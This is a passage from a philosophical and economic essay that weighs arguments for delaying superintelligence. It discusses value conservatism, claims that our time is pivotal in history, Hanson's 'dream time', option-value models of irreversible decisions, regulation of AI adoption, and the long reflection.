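Later writers have not been much more specific about how strong the reason to keep existing things is. Nebel says that conservatives may disagree about its strength. Quigley admits to saying little about it but gives an illustration, in which a reasonable conservative treats a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, and an extreme one treats it as three times as valuable.

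The size of the multiplier matters a great deal. With a multiplier of 1.2, a replacement has to be more than 20 percent better than the original, which is enough to decide between two statues. But people who want superintelligence soon usually expect a far larger improvement, and people who oppose it often expect a catastrophe. If either group is right, a bias of this size would not change the decision. Even the extreme multiplier would not settle the matter for someone who expects life to become ten times better.

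Cohen's essay also leaves open how to add up the bias across a whole civilisation. Bader points out that if every valuable thing gets the same bonus, protecting many minor things can take priority over protecting a few great ones. If the bonus grows faster than the value of the thing, the great ones come first. A new technology that spared every cathedral but ended thousands of small local customs would do well under the second rule and badly under the first.

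### Keeping a whole stage of civilisation

Few value conservatives discuss whether a society should stop where it is, but other writers have. The most famous is John Stuart Mill, in a chapter on the stationary state in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Mill thought that an end to growth in wealth and population, which earlier economists had dreaded, would probably be an improvement. He disliked a life spent struggling to get ahead of others, and he believed that the richest countries needed a fairer distribution of wealth more than greater production. He also wanted some land to stay wild, and hoped that people would be "content to be stationary, long before necessity compels them to it".

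Mill wanted capital and population to stop growing. He expected knowledge, morals and the art of living to go on improving, and he thought inventions would finally shorten the working day, as they should. He also accepted that poorer countries still needed to produce more. His argument is therefore against endless growth, and it is compatible with a machine that does most of the work. He wanted to limit how much anyone could inherit, so he was not trying to preserve the England of 1848 either. Apart from his love of wild places, his reasons were about how much better a stationary society could be.

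Bill McKibben's *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003) comes closer to opposing a transformative technology. McKibben, an American environmental writer, argued that people in rich societies already have enough power over their own nature, and that going further would drain their lives of meaning. His main target was genetic engineering of embryos, which also changes a person's descendants, and he had similar worries about very intelligent machines. He gave the example of running a marathon, which he said matters to the runner because it is hard, and argued that a runner whose parents had chosen genes for extra endurance could never be sure whose achievement the race was.

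McKibben did not oppose medicine for people who are ill, including gene therapy that affects only the patient. He meant the line he drew to be permanent, so his book supports refusing certain technologies and gives little support to building them later. His argument also depends on the claim that "enough" falls at roughly our present level. He tried to support that claim by arguing that the coming technologies differ in kind from earlier ones because they would change the people who use them. People in 1950 could not have given that reason for refusing most of the inventions then ahead of them. But his argument is about comfortable people. A family without clean water does not have enough, and whether a given technology would help them is a separate question from whether it would make running a marathon less meaningful.

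Scheffler's work is about continuity more than contentment. He finds it hard to see how people could have values at all without "conservative impulses", since valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. McPherson quotes this remark from Cohen's notes in *Existential Conservatism*. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks you to imagine knowing that you will live out your normal life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He thinks many of your activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to carry on. If Scheffler is right, much of what matters to us now depends on there being people after us.

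That is a strong reason to avoid human extinction, and so to be careful with any technology that might cause it, but a much weaker reason to prolong the present stage of history. The researcher needs future patients to exist, but would presumably be glad if a new technology cured them early. Scheffler also argued, in an article on immigration, that cultures are always changing, so keeping one alive cannot mean keeping it as it is.

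### Whether a period is a thing to keep

Cohen's examples are mostly particular objects, people and institutions. A period is harder to cherish in his sense because, unlike a cathedral, it ends no matter what anyone does to preserve it.

Perhaps a stage of civilisation resembles a childhood. Parents may be very sad when their daughter's childhood ends, and may remember it as the best time of their lives. They still have no reason to keep her six years old, though they do have reason not to cut her childhood short. Nebel similarly says that it can be bad for a conversation or a piece of music to stop before its proper end, but that there is no reason to prolong it beyond that point. A defender of delay could say that our stage of civilisation is also unfinished. But nobody set a proper length for the age before superintelligence, in the way that a composer sets the length of a song or a purpose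 often determines when a conversation is complete.

McPherson comes closest to valuing the present as a whole, and uses the term "existential conservatism" more broadly than Nebel does. McPherson wants people to appreciate the world as they find it, including nature and what earlier generations have handed down, before they correct its faults. On this account, people who live for an ideal future and people who long for a golden age are both mistaken, because they find the existing world disappointing.

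Anyone who talks as if human life will begin only when superintelligence arrives would do well to be grateful for the world that already exists. But gratitude doesn't tell us how long to keep the world unchanged. McPherson says that loving human life commits one to opposing what threatens it, and to reforming the world for that purpose. A grateful person could campaign for a ban on superintelligence because it might kill everyone, or work on building it in the hope of curing cancer.

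It is therefore safer to treat the present as a collection of valuable things, some of which a given technology would threaten. This leaves out how those things fit together, which people can also love, as they can love a town and not only its buildings. But a town can survive losing some buildings and gaining others, so someone who objects to a change still has to explain how it would affect the whole.

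### Evils that also exist

Value conservatism gives no reason to keep disease, poverty or factory farming, because Cohen limited his principle to things of value. Nebel warns that people may use the principle to rationalise an unjust status quo, and thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than keeping valuable things. Even so, ending an injustice can leave something to regret. Nebel takes from Cohen the example of ancient Egypt, which had slavery and also the pyramids.

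Bader asks whether there should be a matching bias against bad things that exist, and shows that it would lead to disaster. Suppose an existing evil rated at −100 counts as −110 because it exists. Replacing it with an evil of −105 then looks like progress. Once the new evil exists, it counts as −115, so replacing it with an evil of −110 looks like progress too. A society could go on like this until everyone was miserable, even though each step seemed like an improvement. If conservatives avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, Bader thinks they need to explain why it shouldn't also apply to bad ones.

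Delay cannot preserve only the good things, as the principle would. If a technology would have cured a disease, postponing it for twenty years means twenty more years of the disease, unless someone finds another cure. Defenders of delay can fairly reply that there are other ways to reduce existing evils. Vaccines and mosquito nets work against malaria, and a parliament can ban cages for hens without superintelligence. A powerful technology might also make existing evils worse, for instance by making factory farming cheaper. So the existence of these evils does not show that delay is wrong, but anyone who defends delay by pointing to forests and cathedrals should also count the disease and animal suffering it might prolong.

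Good and bad are sometimes hard to separate. Cohen said that even if genetic engineering could abolish envy, he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because they belong to the creatures we cherish. This may be a good reason to keep envy, which is part of many people's characters, but not malaria, which just happens to them.

### People as things worth keeping

Existing people are valuable if anything is, and some will die during any delay. Anyone who values particular existing things should therefore place special importance on keeping particular people alive. Pugh and colleagues draw this conclusion, noting that Cohen's principle favours extending the lives of existing people over replacing them with a new generation. They also argue that the principle limits how people should pursue human enhancement but provides no general objection to it, and may support enhancements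 that preserve what is valuable in us. Nebel's object-affecting version also favours keeping existing people alive, since it fits people better than anything else and implies that new people do not compensate for the loss of existing ones.

The view that what already exists deserves to be kept can favour faster medicine. For example, a language with two hundred elderly speakers will probably die with them. A treatment for ageing might save the speakers and their language, and a conservative who opposed it to preserve the community's way of life would lose them both.

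Value conservatism holds that the people alive today matter as particular people, which supports faster medicine more clearly than faster superintelligence. If researchers can find life-saving treatments without superintelligence, a conservative can want the medicine now and superintelligence later. If they cannot, a conservative should want superintelligence quickly if it would save most of the people alive today, but it might also kill them all. The choice then depends on how likely that is, which value conservatism gives no way to estimate.

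### What delay would save

A transformative technology that killed everyone would destroy almost everything Cohen wanted to keep, but that outcome is bad on nearly any view. Value conservatism is distinctive in what it implies about a transition that goes well, in which humanity survives and most people are better off.

Many things could survive such a transition unharmed. New technology need not destroy paintings or old-growth forests, and a richer society could afford to look after them better if people still wanted to. Practices that depend on being useful are more fragile. Some people still weave by hand for pleasure, but the towns that lived by hand-weaving could not carry on as before once power looms arrived, because their way of life depended on other people needing the cloth. If machines could do nearly all useful work, much of present life would be in the same position.

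For losses of that kind, delay only postpones the loss. An extra twenty years of a good way of life are valuable on any theory that values it at all, conservative or not. Cohen's view adds an objection to destroying a valuable thing, and that objection will be just as strong in twenty years. Bader raises almost exactly this problem in a note. If a thing is certain to be replaced, and we control only the date, it is unclear whether cherishing it means delaying the change. Cohen also extended his principle to things that are certain to exist in the future, so delay might equally show too little respect for the replacement.

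On Quigley's account, the case for delay is somewhat stronger, because the harm lies in breaking people's attachments, and a person who dies before the change never suffers that loss. But children who grow up during the delay will become attached to the same way of life and will have the same reason to ask for another. A slower change might help them more than a later one, since attachments fade and new ones take time to form.

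Delay can prevent a loss, rather than just postpone it, when people use the time to move what is threatened. Egypt built the Aswan High Dam between 1960 and 1970, knowing that the reservoir would flood a long stretch of the Nile valley. During construction, engineers cut the temples of Abu Simbel into blocks and reassembled them on higher ground, where they still stand. The dam also forced some 100,000 Nubians in Egypt and Sudan to leave their homes. Engineers could not move their villages in the same way, because the villagers depended on the river and their fields. A further ten-year delay would have let archaeologists rescue more, and many old people could have lived out their lives where they were born, but the reservoir would still have flooded the villages.

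## The argument that our time is unusual in history

Cohen's reasons for keeping what exists would apply in any century, but some writers think ours is special. One version is that people now have unusual influence over the long-run future. Another, independent version is that people now have unusual wealth and freedom, with enough slack to survive their mistakes.

### Parfit's claim about influence

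The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he called our time the hinge of history, because people were gaining the power to transform themselves as well as their surroundings, and their descendants, if they survived, could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, our time may be the most critical part of the universe's history.

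MacAskill points out that Parfit never argued for the claim in print. In the talk, Parfit gave one brief reason, that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet. Others who accept the claim usually believe in either Sagan's time of perils or what MacAskill calls value lock-in. On the lock-in view, someone will soon invent a technology, usually thought to be superintelligence, that lets the people alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely.

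MacAskill wanted a version of the claim that would help a philanthropist decide whether to spend money now or invest it. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future needs a strong reason to spend it today, such as living at a uniquely influential time. MacAskill's definition of influence counts only direct spending. Under that definition, the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

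### MacAskill's two arguments against it

MacAskill's main argument is about the prior, the probability you should give a claim before looking at the evidence. Under a rule that Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption, you should start by reasoning as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If n people ever live, your chance of being among the m most influential is m/n. With a hundred trillion people, your chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in our galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people, and your chance would fall to 1 in a million trillion.

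Evidence can overcome a very low prior. Someone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards sees a sequence that had about 1 chance in 10⁶⁸ of appearing, and is right to believe what they see. But MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like seeing the cards come out in perfect order, when the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Here the likelier explanation is that we have reasoned badly, perhaps because we notice the events of our own time more than any others. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states, and called it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He exaggerated, but the moment was important because the conquest created the first Chinese empire, so the example is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it first seems.

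Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than that.

The other argument is inductive. If growing knowledge has made each period better at doing good than the one before, we should expect people after us to be more influential than we are. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw, and lived in a society that thought slavery natural. That person would have done more good by leaving money to us than by trying to improve the long-run future directly. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the theory of nuclear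 winter.

### Which prior to start from

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live, so anyone who knew it was true could stop worrying about extinction this century.

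Mogensen suggests that the claim should assume only that the expected number of people is astronomical, which leaves room for an early end. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. The prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/N across all the possibilities, written E(1/N). It is tempting to use 1/E(N) instead, but that can be far smaller. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes

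0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1/77,000,

which is more than ten trillion times as large as one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still small, but mainly because it compares each of us with everyone else alive today, which has nothing to do with when we live. If we ask instead whether this generation will be more influential than any later one, the same reasoning gives at least 10 percent, because if this generation is the last, it has no later rivals. Being the most influential in that sense means little if nobody could have prevented the end. But it shows that we can't assume a long future to prove that the present is unimportant.

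Ord objected to the prior when MacAskill posted an early version of the paper, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, in 2019. Some events that would make a period decisive, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, rule out later decisive periods. Similarly, a vase with the same small chance of breaking each year is most likely to break in the first year, because it can break in a later year only if it survives until then. Ord therefore thinks the prior should be lower for later periods, whereas MacAskill spreads it evenly.

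If nobody knows the chance of the event per period, and every value seemed equally likely at the start, a rule due to the mathematician Laplace applies. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(n + 2).

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord prefers to measure history in lives. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. He favours a variant of the rule that would halve both chances.

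The choice of prior can matter more than the evidence. Suppose our evidence about AI is ten times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it is not. Someone who initially put the probability that this is the decisive century at 1 in 100 million should raise that to about 1 in 10 million, and can still safely ignore the claim. A prior of 1 in 2,000 rises to about 1 in 200, and a prior of 1 in 20 rises to about 34 percent (odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19).

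MacAskill replies that Ord's answer depends heavily on where one starts counting, and would be very different if history began with the first mammals or the first computers. Ord's rule would also have predicted that the most influential people had probably already lived. Ord concedes that this counts against it, since the version measured in centuries gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now. But he reasonably objects that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in this century, which nobody can know just by assuming the future is long.

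Ord estimated the chance that a decisive event is near, while MacAskill estimated the chance that we are among the people best able to do good. These can differ because an event could be near and still be beyond anyone's control. Neither prior seems reliable enough to settle whether our time is unusual, so the answer depends mostly on evidence about particular technologies.

### What the trend in influence shows

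Mogensen also finds the inductive argument weak. It implies that we are more influential than everyone before us, which the self-sampling assumption also makes improbable. This implication seems odd too, because people in 1600 could affect everything that has happened since, including us. MacAskill can avoid this by counting such effects as the results of investment. But his paper counts using one's time to recruit more altruists as investing, while apparently counting shaping the values of a religion in 1600 as spending, and Mogensen cannot find a principle that separates the two.

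A further problem remains even if the distinction is clear. Suppose a coin did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, whether it is spent directly or invested. Direct spending has become much more effective, but that gives nobody a reason to wait, because investing has been equally good throughout.

MacAskill has since changed his mind about how to approach the question. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from the details of a situation had predicted the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI better than people who expected broad trends to continue. He now thinks the next five or ten years "really are a special time", because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. His later paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly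 likely to let people have lasting effects on the future. Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists ways this could happen, including a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings.

This weakens the part of the earlier argument that relied on people being bad at such reasoning. Still, a few years of good predictions about viruses and computing power are only modest evidence that the same people can tell what will matter in a million years.

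### Why growth must end

MacAskill was sceptical that our time is unusually influential, but he thought rapid growth was the strongest reason to believe it is. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to make one of the few inventions that determine what happens afterwards. But this argument applies to a period of perhaps thousands of years, so it does not show that this century is more influential than the next.

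The claim about plenty also starts from rapid growth. In *This is the Dream Time*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) supposes that income doubles only once a century, which is much slower than today. Over a million years, income would double 10,000 times and grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰. Our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so Hanson concludes that growth on that scale seems impossible.

Karnofsky makes the same point with a more familiar growth rate in *This can't go on*. After 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, so every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth might fade away before then, or a catastrophe might end it. If growth sped up instead, it would reach the limit sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20.

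Some readers objected that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more material, and Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, but it is hard to believe that a human listener could get a trillion times as much from it. Hanson similarly accepts that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but thinks creatures like us would gain less and less from the extra detail.

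Another common reaction was that a limit thousands of years away does not matter yet. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom today's growth has only just begun. This is a good way to see that our period is unusual. But the limit is 8,200 years away, which is longer than the time since people invented writing, so the arithmetic is no reason to expect growth to end soon.

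### Why the plenty might be brief

Hanson expects poverty to return because of population growth; slower economic growth alone would not make anyone poor. Incomes have risen lately because output has grown faster than population, and people in richer countries have had fewer children. But some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have kept growing quickly. If one person in a thousand belonged to such a group, and it doubled every 25 years while the rest of the population stayed constant, it would be about as large as everyone else combined after 250 years. If people remain free to have as many children as they like, Hanson thinks such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring average income close to subsistence, where it was for most of history.

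The example assumes that the children stay in the group and keep its habits. Over a few generations many may leave, as people have left other strict communities. Over thousands of years, though, Hanson's argument requires only one group whose children mostly stay.

A reader replied under the essay that universal freedom to reproduce was an unreasonable assumption, because those in charge would restrict it once it caused them problems. Hanson had already made an exception for strong central controls. He has since argued that partial controls would fail, because the people who evaded them would have the most descendants. Preventing that would require controlling nearly all reproduction everywhere, and Hanson thinks humanity is far from being able to coordinate that well.

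Hanson may be too pessimistic about what governments could do over such a long time. But even if he is, some people would have to give up a freedom that most people now have, so present wealth and freedom could not both last forever. New technology might also make the controls possible. Forethought's list of mechanisms includes institutions that advanced AI could enforce, so preserving plenty for a very long time might require the technology that others want to delay.

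Hanson took the essay's name from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which events in the dreamtime set the laws and values of later life. He thinks ours is the most deluded age ever, because wealth protects people from the results of their mistakes and because advertisers and storytellers are far more skilled than any our ancestors met. Yet he suspects that a few choices made in this state, such as those about nuclear weapons or robots, could permanently change what our descendants are able to do.

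In 2024, Hanson decided that he had let himself be distracted by the delusions. He had noticed that there were fewer distinct cultures and that harmful customs faced less pressure, but he had overlooked how fast cultures were changing. He had also thought little about how the effects might develop within the period of plenty, or how painful it might be to return to customs that help a society survive. His revised view makes the present look less comfortable, because people could lose much of what they value through their own changing habits long before growth reaches any physical limit.

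### From influence to delay

If people now have exceptional influence, they should use it carefully, but being careful sometimes means acting at once. For example, a government with a brief chance to secure a treaty on engineered viruses should not miss it by deliberating for another decade.

If superintelligence is what makes a period decisive, postponing it from 2035 to 2080 would also pass much of our influence to the people of 2080. MacAskill's inductive argument suggests that they would use it better, because they would know more. Someone who doubts that we are at the hinge of history may therefore have a better reason to postpone an irreversible choice than someone who thinks that nobody will ever be as well placed as we are. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that people who assume they can do more to make AI go well if it arrives soon overlook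 important considerations on the other side.

A stronger argument from influence supports going slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, warns that AI could force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they did. The bombing of Hiroshima would come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that officials with only 24 hours to decide would probably have taken much riskier action.

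MacAskill recommends slowing such an explosion, but not to the present pace. He suggested that economic growth of around 10 percent a year, nearly three times the current world rate, would be good. Someone who believes the coming years are special can therefore want change that is slower than AI might bring but still much faster than today's.

### From plenty to delay

Rarity is no reason to prolong a period, since terrible periods such as the Black Death are also rare. To justify delay, people who value present abundance have to show that what follows would be worse and that delaying the technology would postpone it.

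Hanson denies that life after the present age of plenty would be so bad. He expects our distant descendants to be "basically happy" near subsistence, with habits that suit their world, much as he thinks our foraging ancestors' habits suited theirs. One can reasonably be less optimistic, since a family with no savings may be happy in most years and lose a child in a bad one. Someone who highly values security and leisure has a reason to want the age of plenty to last, even if Hanson is right about how those descendants would feel.

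Whether delay would help depends on the technology. Hanson predicts that if people could copy human minds onto computers, employers would make copies until wages barely covered the cost of running them. Postponing that invention would keep wages high for longer. But Hanson also predicts that most ordinary humans would live comfortably on their investments, so the humans who lost out would mainly be those without investments.

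A halt to all technological progress could end the present period of plenty rather than prolong it. In Hanson's account, plenty lasts only while output grows faster than population. If output stayed fixed and the population grew by 1 percent a year, average income would halve about every 70 years. This is not an immediate danger, because birth rates are now falling in most of the world, but a permanent halt would bring it closer if fast-growing groups eventually became most of the population.

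Hanson's view also implies that a longer period of plenty would prolong people's confusion rather than help them make wiser choices. He thinks wealth is one of the things that lets people hold false beliefs safely, and that they will think clearly again only when competition returns. But much of his evidence that people are confused is that they have fewer children than they could afford and spend money on things that do not help them leave descendants. Those choices are mistakes only for someone who wants as many descendants as possible, and few people have ever wanted that.

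## The argument for waiting until we know more

One reason to leave big choices to later people, from MacAskill's inductive argument, is that they will probably know more. Economists studying proposals to build on wild land worked out when that is a good enough reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that a project can be worth doing on average and still be worth postponing.

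### A dam worth postponing

Suppose a government can dam a valley this decade or next, and nobody could ever restore the valley afterwards. Building now brings a benefit of 10 this decade. After that, the dam is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a loss of 60, depending on how valuable the drowned wildlife would have been. Biologists will know which by the end of this decade. On average, building now is worth

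10 + ½(100) − ½(60) = 30,

so a planner who replaces each uncertain figure with its average will approve the dam. A planner who waits gives up the 10, hears what the biologists have found, and builds only if the news is good. That is worth

½(100) + ½(0) = 50.

Fisher (1997) admitted in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to having used averages this way, as many other analysts had.

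If the government waited but learned nothing, it would build next decade anyway and expect 20. The chance to learn therefore adds 30, which is the option value. All of it comes from avoiding a loss of 60 half the time, so the argument holds even if the government doesn't mind risk. Waiting is right here because it gains 30 and gives up only 10. If the dam brought a benefit of 40 this decade, the government should build at once, even though the decision is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that they never claimed people should avoid every irreversible action.

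Small changes to the example show what the argument depends on. If nobody studies the valley, waiting is worth 20 and the government should build now. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for less than 20, the government should also build now, since it would collect the 10 and could still escape the worst outcome. As *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes, reversibility is a matter of degree. The argument also depends on the government still being able to build next decade. If the chance of that is below 60 percent, waiting is worth less than 30.

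Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy. Some people want to postpone controls on emissions until the science improves, because money spent on unnecessary controls can't be recovered. But the warming that happens in the meantime may be irreversible too. Delaying a new technology does the same kind of harm if people die while waiting of diseases it would have cured.

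There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over three-quarters of what people would pay for the clean-up. Neither result is much evidence about superintelligence. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the theoretical case for caution holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

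### Learning by waiting

In the dam example, the biologists learn about the valley whether or not anyone builds the dam. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with drilling for oil off California, where a company may have to sink some wells to find out whether there is any oil. When only development can produce the information, the case for doing some of it now is stronger. Economists who study AI disagree about whether it is more like the dam or the oil wells.

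Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone brings the information. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to go back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. While no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none will. If μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disastrous technology would reveal itself, then

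dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability of disaster and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. The best policy in their model is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. In their illustration, a disaster costs an affected industry between one and five times its output, and half the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

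A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement means greater damage if disaster strikes later. It also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by starting late. The opposite holds in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output. Private firms tend to adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

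They warn that nobody knows the right values for these figures, so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. The model's more important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that researchers can already study, but it is a poor assumption for a superintelligence that nobody has built, because going twenty years without a disaster before it exists is no evidence that it would be safe.

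### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover a harm only by using the technology. In the model, the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 100 in each of two periods, with a one-in-four chance that it also does harm of 400 in each. The benefit and the expected harm cancel out, so without learning there is no reason to adopt it. If people can stop using the technology, they should adopt it everywhere at once. They break even on average in the first period, learn whether it is harmful, and continue only if it is not, for an expected gain of 75. Waiting would bring no gain and would not show them whether the technology is harmful.

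If they can never go back, adopting everywhere is worth nothing on average, because they discover the harm too late. Adopting in half the economy is worth about 19, because it gives them an even chance of discovering the harm while the other half is still free of it. In Gans's irreversible case, an optimist about the technology would slow down to learn more, and a mild pessimist would adopt some of it for the same reason. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for general readers in Project Syndicate, therefore recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

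Some products, such as drugs, can be tested in a laboratory instead of through use. Gans thinks laboratory tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, AI may at first discourage students by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by giving each one a tutor. A short trial could miss this change.

Gans was mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and correct. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so small-scale use can help with that risk only if people can learn from weaker or confined systems what a stronger one would do.

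### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn in both ways. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should cap the technology at each date at the level the regulator would choose if it were in charge, given only what it knows. The cap changes as new information arrives, and the firm can do as it likes below it.

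The firm can safely have that freedom because it is more willing to take risks than society is. If it stays below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or is waiting for news that might be worrying, and in either case society would want it to hold back too. The speed limit therefore gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows or wants. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) instead combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

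Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it. Their model also has only one firm, so it doesn't cover a rival beyond the regulator's reach. Within those bounds, it supports slowing a technology down and adjusting the speed as evidence arrives, rather than stopping until a date chosen now.

They think a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful AI systems for at least six months looks premature in hindsight. In their judgement, later systems caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal. This is good evidence that people learn from building AI. It is weaker evidence that the letter was a mistake when its supporters signed it, because continuing may have been too risky even if it turned out well.

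### The long reflection

The economists' models are about learning facts, such as whether a technology is dangerous. MacAskill and Ord apply similar reasoning to values. MacAskill observes that Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet thought slavery was justified. We probably believe some things that later generations will find just as appalling. In a passage collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he concludes that people should put a lot of weight on "moral option value" and keep their choices open.

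The long reflection is a plan for waiting until we know more. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level. It then spends a long period working out what is worth aiming for, and only afterwards takes irreversible steps such as settling other stars. Ord suggested spending centuries or more on the reflection. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be one part in 100,000 of a history lasting a billion years.

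This argument gives only limited support for prolonging the present, because MacAskill's reflection takes place after the dangers are over, among people with far more technology and intelligence than we have. Someone could accept the plan and still want superintelligence first, to help with the thinking. The plan supports delaying superintelligence only if building it would settle humanity's values. One participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought it might, and that a superintelligence launched with the values of 2025 could be a catastrophe by the standards of wiser people later.

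Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary life is full of changes that are practically irreversible. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks the body in charge could fairly be called a "world government". People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could block it forever.

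Some participants in the discussion replied that the alternatives, including extinction, are worse. Another said that the plan only has to rule out changes that are irreversible even in principle, and could allow many that are merely hard to reverse, which would require much less control. But someone else pointed out that with unlimited resources, almost anything except extinction can be reversed. The plan would then permit nearly everything, including changes that no later generation would have the resources to undo. A more modest suggestion was a moratorium on transformative AI lasting some decades, which governments would extend until they agreed on what to do. Hanson's essay is a weaker objection to this proposal, since it accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

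Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach safety without first making the decisions it meant to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and whether to have one is a question the reflection is meant to answer. The same is true of enhancing people's minds so that they reflect better. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* makes the more general point that reducing risk and keeping moral choices open often conflict, so it may be wrong to treat them as separate stages. This seems the most serious objection, because it applies even if everyone is willing to wait.

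Stocker also thinks people would break the agreement. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that it would not wait, and anyone who expected others to defect would have less reason to hold back. There may also be no single answer to find, if good ways of life are incompatible with one another. Reflection would still be useful in that case, because people who learned that reasonable values conflict would have a reason to leave room for several of them rather than commit the whole future to one.

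### Decisions that cannot be left for later

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines which problems people can leave to a future superintelligence that shares their aims. Leaving a hard problem to a wiser successor makes sense if the problem can wait, but the paper gives several reasons why some problems cannot.

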